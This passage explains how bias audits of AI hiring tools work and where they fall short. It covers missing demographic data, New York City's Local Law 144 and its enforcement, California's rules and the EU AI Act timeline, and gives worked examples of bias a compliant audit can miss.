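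Missing group labels can matter more than any of these faults. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. A reader can check how much difference they might make. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 Black women and 50% of the most selected group, for a reported impact ratio of 0.80, and another 50 people had no recorded group. If the other group's rate stays at 50%, the ratio for Black women could be as low as 0.53 (40 of 150 selected) or as high as 1.20 (90 of 150 selected). These limits are extreme because they assume that all 50 people were Black women and that the tool selected either all of them or none. Under that assumption, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues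 could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assigned applicants with no recorded group to groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

Readers should also compare a report's headline with what the auditor measured. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. News coverage can also add unsupported claims. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the 40,000 additional applications in the pymetrics study as coming from "qualified" candidates, but the researchers had no independent measure of anyone's qualifications.

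### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first American law to require bias audits of hiring software, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

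The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median. The auditor must state in the summary how many people had no recorded sex or race. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and rate and explain the exclusion.

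These numbers can be very unstable. In one of the city's worked examples, a group of four men has a scoring rate of 75% and an impact ratio of 1.00. If one more of them had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. The four men make up 2.4% of the sample, which is too large a share for the auditor to exclude.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. The department sets no standard for statistical significance and does not approve auditors. It also forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex, which rules out methods based on surnames and addresses.

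The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight can therefore avoid the audit. This makes compliance hard to measure. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but a company without one may have broken the law, decided that its tool was not covered, or published an audit that the researchers did not find.

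The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and by November 2026 it had more money and staff and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Fines are modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but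 each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### California and the European Union

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The state does not require a bias audit, but in a discrimination case a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An audit can therefore help an employer's defence, though it may help little if it was done poorly. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported that state lawmakers were advancing a bill that would add testing and transparency duties.

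The EU's AI Act classifies most hiring software as high-risk. Providers must assess each system before putting it on the market, usually without an outside auditor, and must examine the training and test data for likely biases. The Act does not set a minimum impact ratio or require paired tests. These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

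### Hidden bias that a legal audit can miss

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. Under New York's rules, both sexes have an impact ratio of 1.00. But the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 150 are men and 50 are women, so women's ratio at the real cut-off is 0.33. An auditor can report both figures, but the law requires only the first.

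The city also lets auditors combine data from different employers and jobs, so opposite biases in two jobs can cancel out. An audit that covers only sex and race will miss a penalty for older women or disabled applicants. If most applicants do not state their race, the auditor must count those applicants but does not have to estimate how the tool treated them.

The law also does not require a paired test. A compliant audit does not have to check whether a screener marks down a cover letter written in African American English, or whether its written reasons leave out a factor that changed the decision. An employer can use last year's records to comply even if it has since rewritten the prompt, which could change how the model treats applicants. An employer in New York that wants to find these forms of bias has to commission more tests than the law requires.
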